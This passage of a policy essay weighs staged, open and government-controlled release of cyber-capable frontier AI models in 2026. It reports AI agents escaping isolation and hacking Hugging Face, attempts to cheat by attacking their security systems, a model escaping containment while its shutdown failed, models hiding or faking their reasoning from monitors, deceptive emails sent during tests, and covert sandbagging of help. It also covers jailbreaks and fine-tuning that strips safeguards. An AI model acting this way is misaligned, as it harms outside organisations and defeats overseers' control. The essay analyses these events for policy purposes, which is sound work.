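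Programmers also keep introducing new flaws. Brockman says OpenAI has started training models to write secure code, and he wants to use the models' mathematical ability for formal verification, or proving that a program has certain security properties. If this works, defenders will have a shrinking number of old flaws to deal with, without programmers constantly adding new ones.

### Mistakes a company can correct

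When a company isn't sure how dangerous its model is, it makes sense to restrict access first. If it admits too few users, it can admit more the next week, but it can't take back published weights. OpenAI lists several things it can do with a model it still hosts: block more requests, reduce a user's quota, require a new identity check, move the user to a lower tier or remove access.

This argument is weaker against general release, where the company also keeps the weights and can close an attacker's account. The company still can't take back output, such as a working exploit the attacker got on launch day. Starting with approved users therefore has some advantage over a public launch, but how much depends on how well the public safeguards work.

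OpenAI's experience with Astra, the model it released in September, suggests that delaying a release can lead to better safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyber requests, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The delay doesn't account for all of the improvement, because Astra was a different model and OpenAI had used new training methods. About one request in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, leaving classifiers and monitoring to catch it.

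### How long the head start has to be

None of this helps if attackers catch up before the repairs are in place. For one flaw on one machine, the policy works if:

H > t(find) + t(verify) + t(fix) + t(install)

- H is the head start: the time from when defenders first use a capability until attackers have a comparable one. Attackers might get it from a rival's public release, published weights, a stolen copy or a reliable jailbreak.
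- t(find) is the time it takes a defender to examine the code with the model and get a report of the flaw.
- t(verify) is the time it takes someone to confirm that the flaw is real and worth fixing, including any time the report spends waiting in a queue.
- t(fix) is the time the software's maker needs to write a correction, check that it breaks nothing else and publish it as a patch.
- t(install) is the time the machine's owner then takes to apply the patch.

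A model that is good at finding flaws directly shortens only t(find). It may also help with verifying and fixing, but people often have to approve the results, and the fixes have to be installed by owners who may never have heard of the model. A model can also make t(verify) longer by producing reports faster than people can read them. Brockman says OpenAI's security team explicitly doesn't want more findings that people have to check.

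OpenAI calls this head start the "defender's window". Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the window as brief and the advantage it gives defenders as potentially temporary. OpenAI's open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, predicts that attacks using AI will become far more widespread and sophisticated within months. Anthropic said in April that defending the world's digital infrastructure might take years, while AI could advance substantially in the next few months. It reasonably concluded that defenders had to start immediately. But if both estimates are right, much of the work will be unfinished when those advances arrive, so it matters a great deal which flaws defenders fix first.

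A head start for defenders is useful even if it ends before every flaw is fixed, because it protects those who finish in time. If two hospitals run the same program, and one installs updates overnight while the other does so once a year, the head start protects only the first.

In another way, the condition is too generous to defenders, because it assumes that attackers can do nothing until H runs out. Attackers can already work back from a patch to the flaw it fixes. Once a patch is out, the machine's owner has to install it before they exploit the flaw, even if no attacker will have a model as good as the defenders' for months.

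Makers can avoid this race by finding the flaw before they ship the software, because then no one has a faulty copy to update. This is a good reason to give early access to the companies that write widely used programs.

### Promote, manage or deny access

The policy paper that introduced the term "offensive overhang" argues that developers usually decide on access by asking how someone might misuse a capability, and seldom ask whether important defenders could use it safely. It proposes three access strategies and recommends more restrictive ones as the risk rises.

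| Strategy | When to use it | Who gets access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk capabilities, including those that open models already match | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders | Little oversight of misuse |
| Manage access | Medium-risk capabilities and some higher-risk ones | Different users get different levels of access, depending on who they are and what they need | Hard to administer, and may favour organisations with more resources |
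| Deny by default | The highest-risk capabilities, such as those that would give poorly resourced hackers the powers of a state | A few carefully vetted defenders, or in the extreme case only the developer and governments | Most defenders go without, which can create an overhang |

Besides opening the model to everyone, a developer could promote access by giving security firms early access or higher usage limits, and a government could pay for trials. Even under "deny by default", the researchers want defenders to benefit from the model. The developer could keep the model to itself and use it to stage realistic attacks on organisations that ask for a test.

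One proposal is to use a model's skill level as a rough substitute for its risk. Skill is measured on a scale from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, which runs from 0 for no cyber skill to 6 for the skill of a well-resourced state. Under this proposal, the developer should plan for the model's highest score, so a model that scores 2 in one area of cybersecurity and 5 in another should be treated as a 5. The developer should then choose which defenders get access based on how securely they can use the model and how many other people depend on them.

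The researchers give a "rapid response force" as one example. They worried that the usual cycle of shipping software, finding flaws, writing patches and waiting for users to install them would become too slow for products with billions of users. An AI developer could instead bring together a small group of trusted organisations to look for flaws in their software before it ships and watch their own systems for intrusions.

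Members might need ways to cooperate without revealing trade secrets. They might also want the developer to limit the model's knowledge of, say, dangerous biology, in case one of their employees tried to misuse it. A government could protect the group from antitrust cases, though it would have to avoid giving big companies an unfair advantage.

The researchers named Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation as examples of the organisations they had in mind. All three were launch partners in Glasswing. The researchers classed this group as managed access, but Glasswing is close to "deny by default" because it gave a very capable model to a short list of users. OpenAI's plan to give access to thousands of verified defenders is a clearer case of managed access.

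The framework doesn't settle which company was right. It sets no fixed score at which a developer should switch strategies, and it acknowledged that nobody yet had a detailed enough picture of the likely attacks to set access levels with confidence. It also warned that attackers would target approved defenders, since breaking into one might be the easiest way to reach the model. Each new member therefore adds some risk as well as protection.

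### The developer has access before anyone else

Release controls apply to customers but not to the company that built the model, which has it first and sometimes runs it without the usual safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during an internal test.

OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure the full extent of their cyber abilities. The agents got past controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI says nobody told them to target Hugging Face. According to Brockman, they combined previously unknown flaws with login details that had leaked online.

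No customer took part in the break-in, so better vetting would not have prevented it. OpenAI later tested the safeguards it was using on its public products at the time and concluded that they would have prevented it. But developers have to switch such safeguards off to find out what a model can do, so a strategy that depends on measuring a model's abilities requires someone to run it in its most dangerous form.

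eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed incidents in which their models accessed real organisations during evaluations.

The break-in is consistent with the claims about spread and repair, and Brockman treats it as evidence for them because it previewed what ordinary attackers may soon be able to do. But it exposes a gap in the head-start condition, which counts the time until attackers catch up and leaves out harm from the developer's own experiments. A company that keeps a model in-house longer to test it more thoroughly may even increase that risk.

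Brockman also conceded that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do in the real world. This complicates differential access, because developers decide how tightly to restrict a model based on what they think it can do. A developer that underestimates a model may choose the wrong strategy for its customers and take too few precautions with its own staff.

### Controls on the developer's own use

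Supporters of differential access can reply that companies should also stage their own use of a model, as OpenAI had started doing before the summer ended. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave some staff access to a model built for long tasks, then paused access after seeing failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI then wrote new tests and added monitoring before letting a limited number of staff use the model again.

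OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, requires safeguards during development for any model at the "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out a complete attack on such systems given only a broad goal.

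The rule became relevant on 7 August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and that it was pausing internal work on the model wherever security fell short. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards.

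Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is scored on the results. OpenAI paused this training for its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The company admitted that it had not monitored every training and test run in which models could use tools.

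Under the new rules, OpenAI monitors all tool-using reinforcement learning and evaluations for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the system reports that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

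OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August and confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. It had also built a test based on the Hugging Face break-in. The test gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and a tempting opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but a model that passes this test could still cause a different kind of incident.

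Less than three weeks later, OpenAI paused again, this time because of an internal research model. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that on 20 September the model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in DNS filtering, which controls the lookups that turn website names into network addresses. The shutdown mechanism also failed. OpenAI did not resume training its most capable models until 1 October.

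*OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported in October that the company would no longer let frontier models reach the internet during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out two reviews that a model must now pass, one before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. OpenAI keeps the model in isolated environments during research, then tests its alignment (whether it behaves as intended) and monitors it closely during staff use. OpenAI also says it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

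These measures make the case for differential access more credible, because they limit the developer as well as its customers. But OpenAI's record so far is mixed. It slowed work on Astra because of its own evaluations, before Astra had done any harm, which is how the policy should work. However, it paused training in both cases only after models had escaped, and the September escape happened after OpenAI had tightened its controls.

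OpenAI also remains the judge of its own safeguards. Its internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for each model, but leadership can reject the advice, subject to oversight by a board committee. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments that other safety-critical industries use, but OpenAI said it was still working towards that standard.

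OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. Their findings could make it harder for OpenAI to overlook a weakness, though OpenAI still decides whether a model goes ahead.

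## The case for open deployment

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra might have Critical cyber abilities. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on X that day that it still meant to make the model generally available. Benzinga's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says Astra AI Will Be 'Generally Available'* (2026) reports that he did not think it was a good strategy "to keep powerful models to a chosen few", though he said OpenAI needed a little longer to release Astra safely because of its cyber abilities.

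Altman was defending general release. Two weeks earlier, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies had defended open-weight release. Both he and the companies object to limiting capable models to a short list of approved users, but they differ on whether the developer has to stay in control of a model after release.

### A monitored service for everyone

In April, Altman (2026) made a broader argument in *Our principles*. He wrote that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or the public will share that power. He prefers the second outcome and wants to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible".

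Open deployment also has a practical advantage, because no company can list everyone who has something to defend. A volunteer who maintains a small program that thousands of companies use, or the only IT worker at a school, may not have heard of Daybreak or may not have the kind of career that helps an applicant get approved. A public release reaches both of them without anyone having to judge whether they deserve access.

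But general release also reaches attackers, and the safeguards that hold them back get in defenders' way. Anyone could sign up for Fable 5 in June, but its classifiers blocked requests to find vulnerabilities, probably the first thing the volunteer would ask for. So general release adds many users but perhaps not many defenders, unless the company also loosens its safeguards. Altman's policy on cybersecurity is closer to Anthropic's than his post suggests. OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for a public release but gave fewer people access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

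OpenAI also defends early release as a way of learning, a strategy it calls iterative deployment. People encounter each new level of ability, find out what it disrupts, and adjust before the next one arrives. If a company improved a model in private for years, nobody outside would have that chance to adjust. Altman now calls the worry about GPT-2 misplaced, but credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment.

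The strategy only works if people can adjust about as fast as the models improve. In August, SiliconANGLE reported Altman's admission that he had been wrong to expect organisations to reinvent their work around new models almost as quickly as the models got better. They first have to change their software, compliance processes and budgets. He thought the lag was good for society because it makes the transition smoother. It is less reassuring in security, since attackers have no compliance processes to slow them down.

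Altman accepts that general release will cause some harm. According to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a Chinese summary of his October interview with POLITICO, he thinks society should tolerate limited harms that it understands in return for AI's benefits and more personal freedom, but never the risk of a catastrophe. He would restrict only frontier models and opposes licences for models a generation or two behind, even if some bad things happen as a result.

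This position is coherent, but someone has to determine in advance which kind of harm a new model could do. So far OpenAI has mostly made that assessment itself. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed an internal alignment evaluation, and *Our principles* allows for periods when users get less freedom in exchange for more resilience.

### A copy for anyone

The dispute over open weights intensified in July 2026. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had come close to the performance of US frontier models at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026), and US officials were considering restrictions. On 24 July, 25 companies and other organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against such restrictions. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reported that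 Microsoft had led the effort and that 235 companies had signed by 2 August.

Google and OpenAI signed the letter, although they sell mostly closed models. Anthropic did not sign. Days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI and Anthropic as both wary of open weights. OpenAI gave up little by signing, because the signers ask the government to leave open models alone but don't commit to publishing their own.

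Nvidia followed the letter with an alliance of companies that build open security tools. Its *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* urged governments to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". The alliance wants defenders to be able to choose between open and closed models. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French open-weight developer Mistral, had argued in March in Nvidia's *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary* that an open ecosystem gives people across the world fair access to AI. People can use a model that anyone can download even in countries where a US company might approve very few users.

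### Locked out during a break-in

The best evidence for open weights comes from Hugging Face, the victim of OpenAI's runaway agents. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 recorded events with frontier models through commercial APIs. The safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

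Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. It finished in hours what would usually have taken days. The attacker's data, including the login details in it, never left the company's systems.

Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose a model they can run themselves and check it before they need it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also told security teams to plan for refusals during an incident. But Hugging Face added that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

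Open weights solved two problems here, refusals and privacy, and a trusted-access programme can solve only the first. Since October, Anthropic's Defense Access tier has covered incident response and malware analysis, so a company that had already enrolled might have avoided most of the refusals. A company that applied during a break-in might still wait two days for an answer. To use a hosted model, the victim also has to send its logs, and any passwords in them, to another company's servers when it has most reason to be careful with them.

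Futurum Group's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones* objects that attackers can download the same model and get no refusals either, and that most corporate security teams lack the chips and skills to run one. Hugging Face has the chips and skills because hosting models is its business. A small hospital would probably need a security firm to run the open model for it, and would then have to trust that firm with its data.

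### Research that doesn't need permission

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) explains why outside researchers want a model's weights and not just an account to use a hosted version. With the weights, researchers can study the model's internals, retrain it, and run exactly the same version years later. Companies regularly retire hosted models, after which outsiders cannot repeat experiments on them. Safeguards also rule out some legitimate studies. For example, one team needed a model without safety filters to simulate how people behave online, including the toxic comments they write.

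Users of a hosted model also depend on the company to tell them what it is doing. The newsletter The Batch reported in *Behold Mythos!* that Fable 5 at first gave deliberately weaker help with building advanced AI, without telling the user. Anthropic had described the practice in the system card, but a researcher who hadn't read it could have taken a weakened answer for the model's best. Dean W. Ball, an AI policy analyst, called the practice "shockingly hostile". Anthropic quickly changed the system so that it either refuses openly or tells the user that an older model is answering. Someone running their own copy would not have had this problem, because nobody else could change the model between requests.

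However, Kapoor and colleagues point out that researchers need the training data as well as the weights to trace the source of a model's biases or check whether it was trained on the test questions. Many open-weight developers keep that data to themselves. Faults that outsiders find may also go unfixed. The signers of the July letter expect a broad community to find flaws and develop safeguards. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, replied three days later that open weights don't necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. The community may well find more faults in an open model, but neither it nor the developer can repair copies whose owners don't want the faults fixed.

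### Competition, and who benefits from it

A small company can adapt a published model instead of paying to train its own, and compete on what it adds. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the computing used to train Meta's Llama 2 models would cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. The company's customers can switch to another supplier without losing the model, and they can use a cheap model for simple work and pay frontier prices only for hard problems.

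Using a variety of AI models can also make software safer. Kapoor and colleagues compare relying on one AI model to the Meltdown and Spectre flaws of 2018, which created widespread security risks because so many computers used chips from Intel or based on Arm's designs. If most defenders relied on the same model to scan their code, they would miss the same flaws. Open weights make it easier to build different models, although this helps less if everyone downloads the same popular one.

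The restrictions on a hosted model can also protect its owner's business. Fable 5's safeguards cover distillation and building advanced AI, two things a competitor might want to do. The Batch compared this to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to write rival programs. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has called the scrutiny of open models possible regulatory capture, in which big companies might use safety rules to keep smaller ones out. According to The Next Web, Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, wrote that he found the list of signatures on the letter less interesting for who was on it than for who was missing.

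Supporters of open weights have interests of their own. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observed that a company's source of revenue helps predict its position. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models to run, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models nobody else has. Kapoor and colleagues thought open weights were unlikely to reduce concentration in the hardware market, where Nvidia makes its money. These interests are a reason to give more weight to cases such as Hugging Face's than to open letters, though they don't refute either side.

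Amodei agreed with the signers that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a "public good" and said Anthropic had never wanted to ban the category. He disagrees with the signers about models that do have such capabilities.

### What a developer gives up

Toh and Jain object to publishing a frontier model's weights because the developer loses control of the model and users can cheaply remove its safeguards. Besides the $200 experiment on Llama 2, they cite one study in which about a hundred training examples undid a model's safety training and another in which even harmless training data weakened it. Researchers have also removed the protections from a hosted model through its fine-tuning service, but the provider of a hosted model can notice this and cut off access.

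This also causes a problem for safety testing. A developer tests one version of a model, but other people then fine-tune it, merge it with other models or connect it to tools, and upload the results for others to alter again. A good test score for the original is weak evidence that the modified versions are safe, and nobody has to test them before people use them.

The signers of the July letter concede that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that altered versions are hard to trace. Altman had the same concern in 2025, when he delayed an open-weight model from OpenAI. Nvidia answers that closed models carry these risks too, and that a determined attacker will find a powerful model somewhere. It wants developers to pair openness with strong safeguards, rigorous evaluation and fast repairs.

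The first half of that answer has some support, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on models that OpenAI had never published. The second half is weaker, because Nvidia does not explain how a safeguard would survive on the attacker's own computer. Amodei mentioned research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio into modular training methods, which might eventually help.

Few of the sceptics want to end open-weight release altogether. Toh and Jain would keep it for teaching models and some research models, and rule it out only for frontier models. Amodei wants all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to undergo mandatory safety tests before release, with the next steps based on the results. So the two sides mostly disagree about which models should be released openly, which depends on how much danger a particular release would add.

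### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues built a framework for judging open models by their marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what people can already do with search engines, existing software and closed models. They argue that it isn't enough to show that criminals could misuse a model. If a model only repeats dangerous information from Wikipedia, withholding it achieves very little.

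The estimated harm from publishing a model's weights can depend on the alternative used for comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a criminal group can break into 10 companies a year with its existing tools and 15 with a newly published model. Publication then adds five break-ins a year. But if the developer would otherwise have offered the model as a hosted service, and the group could have jailbroken it often enough to break into 13, publication adds only two. Weak safeguards on hosted models therefore strengthen the case for open weights, but only because they make hosted release more harmful.

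Kapoor and colleagues applied the six-step framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. One of the six was the cybersecurity analysis by Seger and colleagues, who had argued against open-sourcing the most capable models. Kapoor and colleagues then worked through their own example, the use of AI to find software flaws automatically. The table adds later developments.

| Step | Answer in 2024 | Change by late 2026 |
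|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Individuals, small groups and states search for flaws with automated tools | AI agents can carry out the whole break-in, as they did at Hugging Face |
| Measure the existing risk | Attackers have free tools already, and need only one usable flaw | They can also try to jailbreak much stronger hosted models |
| List existing defences | Layers of protection, scans of one's own code, payments for reported flaws | Approved defenders get some of the strongest models first |
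| Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers automating the search with open models | Frontier models find old flaws and write working exploits, and published weights would offer this without monitoring |
| Judge how easily defenders can respond | They can use the same models, and know their own systems better | Still true, but Mythos turned a known Windows flaw into an exploit in 31 minutes |
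| State the assumptions | Defenders keep better tools and use them, and better models don't tip the balance sharply | People now dispute all of these |

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk in this example was low. That was reasonable for the models of the time but doesn't carry over to a model that OpenAI rates as Critical, such as Astra. Anyone with enough hardware could use the published weights of such a model to attack well-protected systems. But the existing risk has risen as well. Once Kimi K3 is available to download, another open model of the same strength adds little risk. The marginal risk of an open release in late 2026 may be small or very large, depending mainly on how far the model is ahead of those already published. Frontier models are only months ahead of open-weight ones.

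The assumption about better tools has changed the most. Kapoor and colleagues took for granted that defenders would have better access to the latest tools than attackers. Restricted release is now an attempt to give defenders that advantage, and publishing the strongest model on its first day would remove it. Defenders would still have their own source code, logs and staff, which count for a lot, but an attacker needs only one flaw they missed or one machine nobody updated.

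This is also why Amodei doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, his clearest example, he fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to produce. Software is easier to defend because a developer can sometimes write a patch in a day. He wants models tested before release to determine which side they would help more in each field.

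Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework is not enough on its own to decide whether to release a model. It leaves out the benefits of publishing, the downsides of not publishing, and dangers nobody has thought of yet. It can also miss a gradual rise in total risk, because every release can pass the test if each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one published.

### The models nobody outside can use

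Supporters of open deployment also distrust the people who would control the best systems. Kapoor and colleagues noted that whoever controls a closed model decides alone what it will and won't do for everyone else. With open weights, other people can make different choices. In his POLITICO interview, Altman called it unacceptable for one San Francisco laboratory to control the technology and hand out its benefits, which is how he sees Anthropic's approach. OpenAI is also a San Francisco laboratory with unreleased models, and Altman says the best of them are far stronger than any Chinese company's best model.

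The fullest account of this gap is Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published in Axios on 24 November. More than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates said that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than any they had released, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

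The sources were anonymous and described the gap without measuring it, but some of the evidence is public. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model has helped produce hundreds of other proofs.

Some staff thought the safety problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

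Mills describes a proposal to keep future frontier models inside the companies permanently and let outsiders benefit only through products for business, science and other fields. The approved list would then no longer lead to public release, and only the companies' own staff would have full use of the best models. Altman's warning about concentrated power applies to this plan, whichever company adopts it.

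General release would close the gap, but if the staff are right about how these models behave, the public would get systems that their own developers can't control. Open weights narrow the gap less than their supporters suggest, because the companies with the strongest models are not publishing them. A rival's open model puts pressure on those companies but doesn't show what they have internally.

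## The case for government control of early access

When Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing, it decided which software makers, banks and security firms could look for flaws in their own systems first. Supporters of government control think such choices affect national security too much for a company to make alone. In 2026 the US government began making them too, mostly without a law written for the purpose.

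### Why a company may be the wrong judge

A developer knows its model better than anyone else, but it knows less about the people who might use it in attacks. Intelligence agencies follow the foreign hackers who target power grids and hospitals, and they keep most of what they learn secret. Without this information, a company could easily be too relaxed or too cautious about a release. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reported that the administration wanted OpenAI's summer models released slowly because it believed the delay would let intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the models.

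Companies also earn money from releasing a model, while most of the losses from an attack fall on people who never bought anything from them. Financial interest can also affect the choice of early users, because a company tends to start with firms it already works with. Amazon, one of Glasswing's launch partners, is Anthropic's main cloud computing backer, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

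A company also cannot bind its rivals. If one developer spends two months on safety checks and another spends two weeks, the careful one loses customers and the public gets the dangerous capability anyway. A rule that covers both removes that disadvantage. At the end of June, Anthropic argued that strong regulation should include such rules and apply them equally to every frontier developer. A US rule would not cover developers in China, so the argument weakens as their models improve.

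Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) backed a government power to block unsafe deployments, including Anthropic's own, as long as it came with a statutory process that was transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. The dispute is therefore more about how the government should decide than about whether it should have a say.

### Testing by agreement

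The government started with testing agreements, which Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024. These gave federal testers access to major new models before and after release. The testers now work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on 5 May 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that CAISI had also renegotiated the two older agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities.

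Developers may give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. This lets testers measure a model's full abilities, while testing the public version measures how hard the safeguards are to get past.

CAISI cannot stop a release or compel a company to take part. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported that officials told CAISI in 2026 to stop publishing its findings. On 26 June Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two of the president's senior technology officials about the reported instruction. Without published results, customers can't compare a company's account of its model with anyone else's.

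Government testing can itself be dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol internet access during cybersecurity tests in July and switched off important safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain real software. OpenAI had a similar problem with a similar test in the Hugging Face case. A government that wants to measure these models independently must also be able to contain them on its own.

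The White House could also influence a release without test results. In the spring it opposed Anthropic's plan to extend Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes the opposition to national security concerns and doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power.

### Executive Order 14409

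President Trump was due to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May, but rejected the draft a few hours beforehand. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) said he reportedly did so after Sacks raised concerns. One earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days to review a model. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, gives it up to 30 days.

The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes a process with four steps:

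1. Officials develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities and set a threshold on it.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on passes the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, decides after consulting other officials. A model that passes is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to that model for up to 30 days before it goes to "other trusted partners".
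4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

The order places the 30 days before any release to trusted partners, although news reports usually describe them as a review before public release. The government would therefore get a model before an outside group like Glasswing's members. This would add another stage to the start of a staged release.

Every step is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nevertheless describes the order as a significant change, because it was the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment. Trump had cancelled a Biden-era requirement for companies to share their safety tests with the government on his first day in office.

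The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified several ways the scheme could fall short. Major developers might decline to join, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too little time to find the risks. The order provides no new money. If federal agencies collect details of many frontier models in one place, they also create a target for hackers.

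The NSA is an understandable choice, since few other agencies know as much about hacking. But it also breaks into foreign networks, so it has its own uses for unfixed flaws. A government that gets a powerful bug-finder a month before everyone else could use that month to warn software makers or to stockpile exploits. The order creates a clearinghouse to help get flaws fixed, but does not require the agencies to use their early access for that purpose.

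### Fable 5 goes offline

The no-licensing clause covers only the order's section on frontier models, and the order leaves agencies' other legal powers unchanged. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June it received a directive, under export control law, to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Export controls usually cover goods and technology that leave the country, but they can also cover access by foreign nationals inside it. The directive therefore applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

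This was the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm advised clients to check whether their own software might be calling the models without anyone noticing.

Anthropic said the letter gave no specific reason. The company understood that the government had heard of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but it considered the bypass minor. It objected to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and said the same standard would stop almost every new frontier model. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had a factual basis.

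An official could reply with the companies' own argument for restricting access first, that it is better to make a mistake one can correct. But that argument supports a short suspension with a quick review more than an unexplained one with no end date. The government had also helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but it and the developer had not agreed on what kind of jailbreak would justify a shutdown. Anthropic and several other companies have since started drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks, partly to give governments a standard for when to act.

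### Twenty approved customers

On 26 June the government used a different method with OpenAI, which was about to launch GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked OpenAI to start with a small group of customers. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent the government names and the government gave feedback. The government initially approved about 20 customers, whom OpenAI didn't name.

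OpenAI agreed to this reluctantly. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said the process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The company called it a short-term step and the best path to a wide release within weeks. OpenAI had judged that Sol was below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so the government was asking for more caution than the company's policy required.

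OpenAI described its participation as voluntary, and no directive forced it. But OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose two models for two weeks because of government action, so a government request would have been hard to refuse.

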